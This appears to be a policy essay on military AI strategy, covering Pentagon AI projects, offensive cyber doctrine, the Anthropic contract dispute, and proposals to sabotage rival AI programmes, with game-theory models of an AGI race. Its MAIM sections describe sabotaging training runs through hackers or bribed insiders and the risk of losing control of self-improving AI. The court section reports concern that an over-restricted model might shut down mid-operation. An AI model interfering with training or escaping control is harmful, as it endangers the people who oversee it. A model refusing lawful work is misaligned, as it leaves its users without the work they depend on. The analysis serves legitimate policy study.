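| Agent Network | AI agents help to run battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it. |
| Ender's Foundry | Better simulations keep US forces ahead of enemies who use AI. |
| Open Arsenal | Technical intelligence leads to new weapons in hours instead of years. |
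| Project Grant | Deterrence moves from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". |
| GenAI.mil | Three million soldiers and civilian staff get leading commercial models, at every level of secrecy. |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents change how the department does its office work. |

Each project has one leader, who must report progress every month, and Hegseth wanted the first demonstrations within six months.

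Two of the seven projects are mostly for desk work, and simulations help a defender as much as an attacker. Agent Network and Open Arsenal fit the offence claim better, because they aim to shorten the time between learning about an enemy and striking it. Project Grant is the hardest to judge, since the public text describes it in a single sentence. If "dynamic pressure" means moving forces about to see how a rival reacts, the rival will have to work out whether those moves are a test or the start of an attack. A classified annex covers further work.

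Hegseth also told the Pentagon's AI office to get the newest models into use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. There is a good reason for haste, because after the jump in hacking ability in April 2026, a force still using the previous year's model would have missed many flaws that its enemies could find. But a month is a short time to learn how a new model fails, and testers would have to start again with each release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by statute, and Hegseth told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war.

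The most quoted sentence in the memorandum is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a model to do what its makers and users intend, which would mean Hegseth was ready to field weapons software that might not behave as intended. In office English, alignment can also mean getting departments to agree, which would make the sentence an ordinary complaint about slow decision-making. Hegseth did not define the word, and the surrounding passage, about adoption rates and cycle times, fits either meaning. The measurements he chose are clearer evidence of his priorities. He ordered monthly figures on how fast the projects deploy AI, and tied future funding to how much people use a system and what it does for their missions, but he did not order a separate count of its mistakes.

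Finally, he gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under such a clause, a supplier cannot prohibit the Pentagon from using its AI in any way the law allows.

The memorandum is better evidence that Hegseth feared falling behind than that he believed attack has the advantage. He wanted more lethal forces, but he did not argue that attacking is cheaper than defending, and most of his orders would make equal sense for a military that expected to be attacked.

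### Meeting hackers on their own ground

The cyber documents are closer to Schlieffen's preference for attack. In its 2015 strategy, the Pentagon told US forces to "be prepared to defend" the country. War on the Rocks' *Defending Forward* notes that the Department of Defense (2018) dropped the words about being prepared. US forces would now "defend forward" by disrupting malicious activity at its source, even when that activity fell short of armed conflict.

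Suppose Russian hackers rent a server in a third country and use it to probe American power companies. A purely defensive force would warn the companies and help them block the intruders. A force that defends forward would break into the rented server and disable the hackers' tools.

The 2018 strategy promised to "preempt, defeat, or deter" serious attacks on infrastructure. In practice, defending forward often interrupts a campaign that has already begun, so it is usually milder than a pre-emptive attack in the strict sense. The strategy also had US forces preparing cyber capabilities for a future crisis or war, which is harder to call defence. But it endorsed United Nations work on rules for cyberspace, including one against damaging civilian infrastructure in peacetime. The Pentagon already had some of Hegseth's impatience, and wanted to work at "machine speed", give up its "zero defect"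 culture and innovate faster than its competitors, although it promised to accept risk deliberately.

"Persistent engagement" means operating against adversaries in cyberspace continuously, not just occasionally. The Cipher Brief's *Triggering the New Forever War, in Cyberspace* traces the idea to the scholars Richard Harknett, Emily Goldman and Michael Fischerkeller. In 2017 Harknett and Fischerkeller argued that deterrence was of little use in cyber conflict, and that the United States should loosen the limits on Cyber Command, its military hacking force. Deterrence works best against rare, visible acts such as a missile launch, whereas hackers act every day and deny it, and no single theft justifies a war. General Paul Nakasone, then head of Cyber Command, made the official case in an NDU Press article (2019). He argued that a force that operates only sporadically is less likely to disrupt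 enemy plots, so "we must take this fight to the enemy".

The policy outlived the first Trump administration. Under President Biden, the Department of Defense's *DoD 2023 Cyber Strategy Summary* (2023) reported "a significant number" of operations since 2018 and described them as disrupting attacks before they could affect the country.

On 6 March 2026 the White House published *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026). It promises to "detect, confront, and defeat cyber adversaries before they breach our networks", and to respond to cyberattacks by non-cyber means as well. It cites as achievements the cyber support for the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites and for the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Unlike the 2018 summary, it names neither China nor Russia as a threat. Two of its promises go well beyond the Pentagon's 2018 description of defending forward. The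 government will give private companies incentives to identify and disrupt enemy networks, and it will adopt AI agents to scale up both defence and disruption.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds that each of the strategy's six pillars mirrors earlier policy, and most of them concern regulation, safer networks and training. Fattahi (2026), in *Trump's Cyber Strategy*, sees a decisive turn to offence, made while the administration was cutting deeply into the agency that helps civilian organisations defend themselves. Both are largely right. The language on offence had been moving in this direction for eight years, but the cuts changed the balance between offence and defence more than stronger wording could.

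### China and Japan

Chinese strategists have had a similar idea for much longer. Mao Zedong wrote in 1936 that the only real defence was active defence, which he described as "defence for the purpose of counter-attacking and taking the offensive". The Chinese government still calls its military strategy "active defence". In its 2015 white paper, *China's Military Strategy*, it promised not to attack unless attacked, but combined strategic defence with operational and tactical offence. On this account, China would never start a war but might attack hard once it decided that somebody else had started one.

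Much then depends on what counts as starting. *The Science of Military Strategy*, by Chinese military scholars and published in English in 2005, distinguishes the first shot in politics from the first shot in battle. On its view, if another party violates China's sovereignty, China may open fire first and still regard itself as the defender. Beijing could treat a declaration of independence by Taiwan as such a violation. The US military uses the term "active defense" more narrowly, to permit "limited offensive action and counterattacks". A Lawfare article on the 2018 strategy compared defending forward with this American version.

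China's plans for AI also resemble Hegseth's. The government's 2019 white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and in 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress to speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, reported in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that some Chinese military thinkers expected combat to become too fast for human minds to follow. The military's purchases look more ordinary. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 343 AI contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2020. They covered autonomous vehicles and target recognition, but also maintenance and logistics. However, these contracts predate the wide use of chatbots.

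Japan is a more surprising case, because its constitution renounces war and its governments have long described their defence policy as exclusively defensive. Yet its *National Security Strategy* of December 2022 introduced "active cyber defense" to remove the threat of serious cyberattacks in advance, even when they would not amount to an armed attack. A law of May 2025 lets the police, and in graver cases the armed forces, enter and disable an attacker's servers, normally with prior approval from an independent body. The American strategy of 2026 does not mention such an outside check. Japan had strong reasons to avoid offensive language, so the argument for disrupting hackers first must appeal beyond the United States.

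### Testing the argument

None of these governments sets out the whole case for offence in one place. Pieced together, the argument is that rivals will arm themselves with AI regardless, the faster side will win, and nobody can defend everything, so a prudent state should disrupt its enemies before they attack.

Rivals will almost certainly field AI. Anyone can download a model that is about half a year behind the best at hacking, so a country that held back would deny its enemies little. How much rivals build, and what kind, is less certain, because it depends partly on what they see others doing. Chinese planners can read Hegseth's memorandum, and predicting a race helps to cause one if the planners hurry because American forces intend to turn intelligence into weapons within hours.

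The first step also leaves open how to respond. The best response to a rival's AI might be better air defence or faster software repair. The first step also gives less reason for haste if the United States really is ahead, because a country with a lead can give up some of it to allow time for testing. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," Trump told reporters when he called off an order on AI in May, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026).

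In these documents, speed can mean how soon a ministry gets a new model, how soon its people learn to use it, or how quickly they act in battle. There is good evidence that AI can help military staff work faster. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used AI to target artillery as efficiently as the best American unit of recent times, with 2,000 fewer people, according to a study described by the Associated Press. During the war with Iran, Air Force special operations troops used software to lower the classification of top-secret intelligence within seconds so they could share it with drone operators.

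But a force can gain one of the three kinds of speed without the others. A new model every month does little for a unit that has not yet mastered the last one, which is Danzig's point about the feast and the wired jaw. Acting faster can also lead to more mistakes even when accuracy improves. Suppose a staff approves 100 targets a day and gets 2 per cent of them wrong. With AI it approves 1,000 and gets 1 per cent wrong. Its error rate has halved, but it now approves ten wrong targets a day instead of two. In a war, a commander may accept that to get the 990 right ones. In a crisis before a war, where one wrong strike could start the fighting, the slower staff would be safer.

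The claim that nobody can defend everything is the strongest of the four. Most of the networks an enemy would attack belong to private companies. A defence ministry cannot order them to install updates, and the earlier figures on slow repairs suggest that many won't do so unprompted. Still, a state can always defend more than it does. If it cuts its civilian cyber-defence agency and then says its networks are too weak to protect, its own choice caused that weakness. A state cannot disrupt every attacker either, particularly when rogue actors can run capable models on their own machines.

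That weakens the last step, where the argument becomes a case for offence. In that step's favour, hackers need servers, stolen passwords and working tools, and replacing them takes time and money. An operator inside a hacking group's network may also learn whom it plans to attack next and warn the victims. The benefit depends heavily on how quickly the hackers recover. Suppose there are 100 active groups and Cyber Command can carry out 100 operations a year. If each operation disables a group for two months, about 17 groups are disabled at any moment. If AI helps the groups rebuild in two weeks, the figure falls to about 4. Cyber Command could use AI to quadruple its operations and bring the figure back to about 15, but both sides would then be working four times as hard for roughly the same result.

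Offensive defence, unlike a firewall, creates the problem Jervis described, in which defence looks like offence. Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* explains that a state may break into a rival's network only to watch for attacks, but a rival that discovers the intrusion cannot tell whether its purpose was to watch or to prepare an attack. Private companies would add to the confusion, because if an American firm disabled the wrong server in Shanghai, Chinese officials would have to guess whether Washington had ordered it.

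### Does persistent engagement reduce attacks?

American officials think persistent engagement works. The Pentagon headlined one account *'Persistent Engagement' Strategy Paying Dividends, Cybercom General Says*, and the 2023 summary described the policy as grounded in real-world experience. But a count of operations measures effort, and to show that the effort works, officials would have to show that attacks were fewer or less harmful than they would otherwise have been. Much of what they know is secret.

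Two operations have become public in some detail. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that Cyber Command had cut off the internet connection of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake social media accounts, on the day of the 2018 congressional elections. In 2020 Cyber Command disrupted Trickbot, a network of hijacked computers that criminals used to spread ransomware, while Microsoft attacked the same network through the courts. The criminals soon began to rebuild. These cases are good evidence that the United States can interrupt an enemy at a chosen moment, which is valuable on election day, but they provide little evidence that such operations reduce hostile activity for long.

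Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict, explained in *The Implications of Persistent (and Permanent) Engagement in Cyberspace* (2019) that each operation could dampen the enemy's activity, as supporters expect, or provoke more attacks. The second outcome would be Schelling's spiral. A useful test would compare groups that Cyber Command disrupted with similar groups that it left alone, over a year or more. Cyber Command may have the data for this, but it presumably goes after the most active groups first, which could bias the comparison.

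### Caution in uniform

Some of the people who would use these weapons are less impatient than Hegseth. In May 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Tampa that troops "have to be very careful" about how they use AI in killing. He could imagine AI choosing targets one day, but people would first need confidence that it would deliver violence "only where we intend". His colleagues at the conference spoke mostly about using AI for paperwork. Melissa Johnson, the command's head of acquisition, wanted AI to take over mundane tasks and to enhance an operator's judgement without replacing it.

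When the Associated Press asked about Bradley's remarks, a Pentagon official said anonymously that the aim was to help troops find and strike targets faster. Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought both descriptions were accurate, but said the public often underestimates how cautious the American military is about new technology, because commanders want to avoid hitting their own side or civilians. If she is right, the officers carrying out a policy of speed will slow it somewhat. But Hegseth's memorandum is designed to erode that caution. Under it, an exercise that makes no meaningful use of AI faces a funding review, and a commander who waits for more tests will look bad in the monthly figures.

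### The dispute with Anthropic

The sharpest resistance came from a supplier, Anthropic. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare.

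Anthropic's terms already allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations, so the dispute was mainly about who sets the limits on military AI and only partly about offence. The two restrictions were contractual promises. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used the model.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he said he might use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude, or label the company a supply chain risk, a category meant for products that could expose the government to spying or sabotage. He was threatening to treat Claude as both essential to national security and a danger to it. Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth applied the label under two different laws.

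The courts have split over the two labels. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one and found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She noted that the Pentagon had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority took seriously the possibility that an overly restricted model might shut down and make an important operation fail.

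The rulings can be reconciled because the two laws define the risk differently. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that, under the broader law, the appeals court considered a supplier a risk if it could manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever its motives. Anthropic cannot turn Claude off remotely, but it shapes the model's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon needs new versions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deceptive acts such as sabotage, not at a company that states its restrictions openly. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

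The Pentagon has a fair argument about reliability. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's side, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier reserving control over lawful uses creates uncertainty for the people whose missions depend on it. That is a good reason to buy from somebody else, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a much weaker reason to punish the company. Military veterans were also divided over Hegseth's position. The case record at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* includes a brief for Anthropic from former service secretaries and retired senior officers.

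Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported the company's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The court had not decided by 20 November, and the second label stands until it does. Writing that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely.

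If the "any lawful use" clause prevails, the only remaining limits on military AI will be the law and the Pentagon's own rules. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. But the Pentagon can rewrite its directives, and Hegseth's memorandum ordered the AI office to bring existing AI guidance into line with his orders.

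On 13 November 2026 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office, after Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) quotes the office's head, Cameron Stanley, as saying its new mission is to ensure "decisive military superiority across every domain". The new name does not reflect a technical advance, and existing regulations still apply.

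The redesigned website may matter more than the name. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it listed only two officials, Stanley and his deputy. As of late November, Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI software for command and intelligence, which officers already use to plan and carry out operations. In January Hegseth had promised a "single accountable" leader for each of his seven projects, but Maven is not one of them.

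## Proposals to attack a rival's AI programme

Hegseth's memorandum is about giving American forces better AI than their enemies have. Some writers outside government argue that a state falling behind in AI should threaten to wreck the leading state's programme before it produces something nobody can resist.

### The belief in a decisive lead

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" about two kinds of AI that do not yet fully exist: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most of the mental work that people do, and superintelligence, which would be far better than people at nearly all of it. The doctrine holds that whoever builds such AI first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its owner could disarm everyone else with little loss to itself and stay on top afterwards. AI would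 first take over AI research, which would carry the leader further ahead. The leader would then use its AI to design and mass-produce new weapons, and use or threaten to use them to shut down every other AI programme.

How much a lead matters depends on how much AI speeds up research. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China, and research goes ten times faster once AI can do it unaided. In the six months before China reaches the same point, American laboratories make five years of progress at the old rate. China then speeds up too and is still six months behind, but six months of research now makes a large difference between the two armies. The lead is much less frightening if research only doubles in speed, because six months then equals one year of progress at the old rate.

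Some prominent people hold the belief or come close to it. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that the advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". RAND's Jim Mitre was more careful, telling a Senate committee in March 2025 that AGI "might" bring a first-mover advantage through a "decisive wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025).

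Nuclear weapons are the hardest test of the belief. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find its submarines at sea and its missile launchers on the move, hit nearly all of them before anyone gave the order to fire, and shoot down any missiles launched by those that survived. If a rival has 200 launchers and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the attacker has only a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all, and on average two survive. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying every launcher, its chance of missing each one could be no more than about one in 20,000. Good missile defences would relax that requirement, but they would have to work the first time they were used in a real attack.

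The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI could do this. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), which RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that an attacker cannot rehearse against the real enemy, while the enemy can build decoys, move its forces at random, keep its command computers off any network and find other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon worries more that AGI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction, which is the rogue-actor claim.

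Nobody knows what a superintelligence would think of, but that uncertainty applies equally to the defences a rival's own AI might invent. Even if Fearon is right, AI could still lead to war because, as Karl Mueller of RAND points out in the same collection, leaders act on what they expect a technology to do. Europe's generals were mistaken about the power of attack before 1914, and leaders who wrongly expect a rival's AI to disarm them could strike first.

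### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In the best-known proposal, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power would stand by while a rival built a superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect the United States to threaten the most advanced AI projects in China and Russia, and China and Russia to threaten American ones. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

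The threat has several levels, starting with spying to learn what a rival is building and where. The next level is secret sabotage, in which hackers or bribed employees interfere with a model's training so that it performs poorly. If that fails, the attacker can move on to open cyberattacks, for example on a data centre's power supply, and then to bombs or missiles. The last level is a wider conflict over things unconnected with AI.

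Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to deter because AI projects are easy to damage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, explains that the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be buried easily. It describes security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax and notes that a few broken links in the supply of chips could hold a country up for months or years. A country in the lead could protect all this only by spending time and money it needs for the race. If it expects to lose the project anyway, it may prefer to negotiate limits and let inspectors in.

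Hendrycks and Khoja propose one activity in particular as a trigger, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design the next generation of AI entirely by themselves. They think this is the most likely route to a dominant lead. They also think the country doing it could plausibly lose control of the result, so even its allies would have reason to be alarmed.

Supporters of sabotaging a rival's AI programme describe the threat as pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Most of what they propose would be prevention rather than pre-emption, because a country that is training a model is not about to attack anyone. They reply that a bid for total dominance is itself aggressive, which makes sabotage a form of self-defence. Governments could stretch that reasoning to justify attacking almost any competitor that was getting stronger. Iran is also a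 poor comparison because it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also cites older precedents. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, better known as a pacifist, favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war before it could build a bomb, and American officials later drew up plans against China's nuclear programme. These cases show that serious people consider preventive attack when a rival is about to acquire a terrible weapon. But they are cautionary, because the United States attacked neither country and both built nuclear weapons.

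### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

The name is a deliberate reference to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each side could destroy the other even after a full nuclear attack. The two arrangements differ at every stage, starting with what triggers them.

Satellites and radar can detect a missile launch, although nuclear warning systems have produced false alarms. AI research is harder to observe because it happens in buildings that look the same from above whatever the computers inside are doing. Even a spy with good access might struggle to tell when AI has gone from doing 90% of the research to doing all of it. Mazarr, a RAND researcher, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack, and that rivals would watch each other with near-paranoid intensity. He co-wrote one of the first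 critiques of the proposal, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025).

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without specifying exactly what would trigger it. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested them by taking down the American power grid. That is a reasonable point about vague threats, but a power cut is obvious to everyone, while a laboratory's progress is harder to judge from outside. If Chinese intelligence believes an American laboratory has nearly automated its research, and the laboratory's managers know they are only halfway there, the managers won't realise they are close to provoking an attack.

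Estimates also differ on how long a rival would have to react. One critic, David Abecassis, thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years, which would leave plenty of time. If Abecassis is right, they would fall back on earlier triggers, which have a wider margin of safety but also catch more ordinary research.

The effect of the attack is also less certain than that of a nuclear strike, since every leader knows that a surviving missile can destroy a city. Attacking a data centre destroys machines, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that progress also comes from better algorithms and hardware, which such an attack would hardly stop. If laboratories became very hard to sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left. Mazarr thinks that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland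 without using nuclear weapons. His objection is convincing against a bombing campaign, but much less so against hackers who spoil one important training run.

Rehman and colleagues also point out that a country that gives up its project loses as much as one whose project is successfully attacked, so it may as well try. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100, that the programme costs 10, and that sabotage destroys the programme but does no other harm. Racing is worthwhile if it has more than a 10 per cent chance of success, so saboteurs would have to succeed more than nine times in ten to deter it. Nuclear retaliation can deter an attack even when it is far less certain. If a surprise attack gains 100 when the victim cannot respond and loses 10,000 when it can, a 1 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to make the attack a loss on average.

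Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined rival might carry on despite the threat, but argue that the threat would still force it to spend money on protection, push it towards less dangerous methods and expose its intentions if it refused to talk. These effects could be useful, but they would slow a rival down rather than deter it.

A country that suffers a nuclear attack can still retaliate from its submarines, but a country whose sabotage fails has shown its hostility to a rival that is now more careful and may soon be much stronger. That puts it under pressure to turn quickly to something more violent. Mazarr says MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace held because neither side could win by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics should not judge MAIM as a system of retaliation, because it only has to hold for some years, until states can agree on an arrangement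 they can verify. That is fair, but it also means the long nuclear peace is no evidence that MAIM would work.

Secret sabotage could also lead governments to false conclusions. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the threat works even if the victim can't tell who did it. But large training runs also go wrong by accident. A laboratory whose model comes out badly could blame a faulty batch of data or the Chinese intelligence service, and a nervous government might believe it was sabotage when the data was at fault. If the sabotage is too subtle to notice, it doesn't serve as a warning.

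### When prevention would pay

RAND has also studied how likely such attacks are. Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper that RAND later published as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. An attack seemed more likely from a state trying to preserve its monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a rival from gaining a monopoly. The newsletter Import AI summed up their answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI".

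A simple calculation helps to explain why the probability is low. Suppose a government thinks that a rival's monopoly would mean a loss of 100, and that there is an even chance of one. Its expected loss from waiting is 50. An attack would bring a loss of 40 from retaliation and war, and would reduce the chance of a monopoly to 20 per cent. The expected loss from attacking is therefore 60, so the government waits. If it thought the attack would reduce the chance to 5 per cent, the expected loss would be 45 and it would attack. To attack, leaders therefore need to believe that the rival's AI is very dangerous, that an attack would stop it, and that they can bear the war. If the rival were a nuclear power whose retaliation would mean a loss of 200, that loss would exceed the 50 expected from waiting, so the government would not attack even if success were certain.

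This resembles Schelling's threshold for a surprise attack, but the government has longer to decide. In Schelling's example, the alarm proves true or false within minutes. A government considering a preventive attack can usually wait another month for better intelligence, until it believes that the month will be decisive.

The finding about monopolies is a problem for MAIM, which is mostly about laggards attacking leaders. A state that already has AGI would know what it stood to lose, and it might have new weapons that made an attack easier. A laggard would have to attack a stronger country based on a forecast. The Russell and China precedents both involved a country with the bomb trying to keep another country from getting it, so they fit the RAND finding better than MAIM, though in both cases the stronger country did not attack.

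It is also unclear whether China's leaders hold the belief that would make them attack. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, expects China to follow American progress closely, because American laboratories are not secure enough to hide it. But it notes that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. Mazarr likewise found that most accounts describe Chinese experts as seeing a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. He accepts that a single dramatic advance could change this.

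### A race game with numbers

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), another RAND paper, uses game theory to study when rivals would slow down without any attack. In its model, two identical countries each choose either to proceed carefully or to race, which takes resources away from safety. The model assumes that one or the other will build AGI. The winner gets a payoff A, and the other gets a smaller payoff B from adopting the technology later. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, the careful country's chance falls to x, below one half. If either races, both suffer a loss c, which represents accidents, misuse and war.

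If A = 100, B = 40, x = 0.2 and c = 10, the expected payoffs are as follows, with the American payoff listed first.

| | China is careful | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States is careful | 70, 70 | 42, 78 |
| United States races | 78, 42 | 60, 60 |

The United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever China does, the United States does better by racing. It gets 78 instead of 70 if China is careful, and 60 instead of 42 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 60, although both would have got 70 by being careful.

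A country that races alone improves its chance of winning, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), or 18 in this example, but it also incurs the cost c. Restraint becomes stable once c exceeds 18. If c is 25, racing alone yields 63, so a country that expects its rival to be careful will be careful too.

It will still race if it expects its rival to race, because 45 is better than 27. The game now has two stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on whether the countries trust each other. With these payoffs, each country needs to be at least 72 per cent sure (18 divided by 25) that the other is holding back before it will do the same. If c rises to 50, 36 per cent is enough. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) think that the race to superintelligence already resembles this second game. They argue that the assumptions that make winning look so valuable also make a race likely to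 end in war or in loss of control over the AI.

Other things besides fear of disaster can change the result. If c is 10 again and a treaty guarantees the loser a much larger share of the benefits, so that B is 80, the better odds from racing alone are worth only 6. That is less than the 10 a side loses by racing, so restraint is stable again. Anything that makes cutting corners less helpful has the same effect, because it raises x.

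Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, both countries earn money from ordinary AI. In the first example, a country that races alone has a net gain of 8 if AGI arrives. If each country must stick to one pace and AGI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving each round, restraint is stable as long as careful development earns about 0.9 more per round than racing. If the chance is one in two, it has to earn 8 more. Restraint is therefore easiest to agree on while AGI still seems distant, which is also when governments feel the least urgency about it.

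None of these versions lets a country attack, but *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models two sides that can sabotage each other. Mutual sabotage is the dominant result, even though cooperation would give both sides the highest economic growth. Adding wonder weapons or pre-emptive strikes worsens the outcome, while large shared risks can make cooperation possible. Root's result supports the prediction in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals will sabotage each other, but it is much less reassuring about what follows.

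### Two Moonshots

Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments agree about the risks and rewards, but even people in the same room disagreed about them in Two Moonshots, a RAND exercise. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs. Participants advised the President on a crisis in a meeting chaired by a simulated National Security Advisor. They first learned that China was starting a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then an American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked for government help.

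The exercise is part of a series whose players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders, according to RAND's Rich Girven. By late 2025 the series had held 52 two-hour sessions, totalling more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 or 14 people a session. If attendance at Two Moonshots was typical, about 80 people played it.

Participants who thought that AGI gives a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough to bypass the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or counter China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Participants also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether an advantage would last.

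The exercise cannot prove that belief in a first-mover advantage causes aggressive advice, because the players already held their views when they arrived. People who are hawkish about China may be more inclined to believe in the advantage. The players also faced no real consequences for their advice. But the pattern fits the calculations above, and it suggests that one hurried technical judgement could determine a government's response.

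### Surviving an attack instead of threatening one

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the United States hard to hurt instead of attacking a rival's programme. In nuclear strategy, to ride out an attack is to absorb it and still be able to respond. Their plan combines a more resilient AI industry with new ways to counter any weapons a rival's AI produces. It aims neither to win the AI race nor to slow it. It applies Schelling's reasoning about hardened bases to computers. A rival has less reason to attack American data centres if doing so would achieve little, and Washington has less reason to strike first if a rival's breakthrough would not leave the country helpless.

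Mazarr's version, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, adds a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little to rely on promises alone, so he also wants better intelligence and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. His case depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one side gains everything.

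Hendrycks and Khoja think that hardening makes things worse. They write that a hidden, heavily protected race would invite "panic and uncontrolled escalation", and that wary rivals will not accept limits unless they can detect and stop cheating. They are right that protection can look threatening, because a data centre under a mountain that can survive an attack also suits a government that wants to build a superintelligence in secret. This is an example of Jervis's problem of defence that resembles offence.

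*Superintelligence Strategy* advises states to avoid drastic hardening against sabotage, but it also aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. These goals are hard to reconcile because a laboratory that keeps criminals from stealing its models will usually be harder for foreign hackers to sabotage too.

Enforcement is also possible without sabotage. In one of the repeated games that Abraham and colleagues describe, if one country cheats, its rival races too from then on, and the threat of this can be enough to keep both careful. It works only if each side detects cheating promptly and AGI is not about to arrive. The case for threatening sabotage is therefore strongest late in the race, when the risk of a mistake is also greatest. Earlier, resilience seems the better investment, because stronger networks and spare capacity help against ordinary hackers even if no country ever gains a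 decisive lead.

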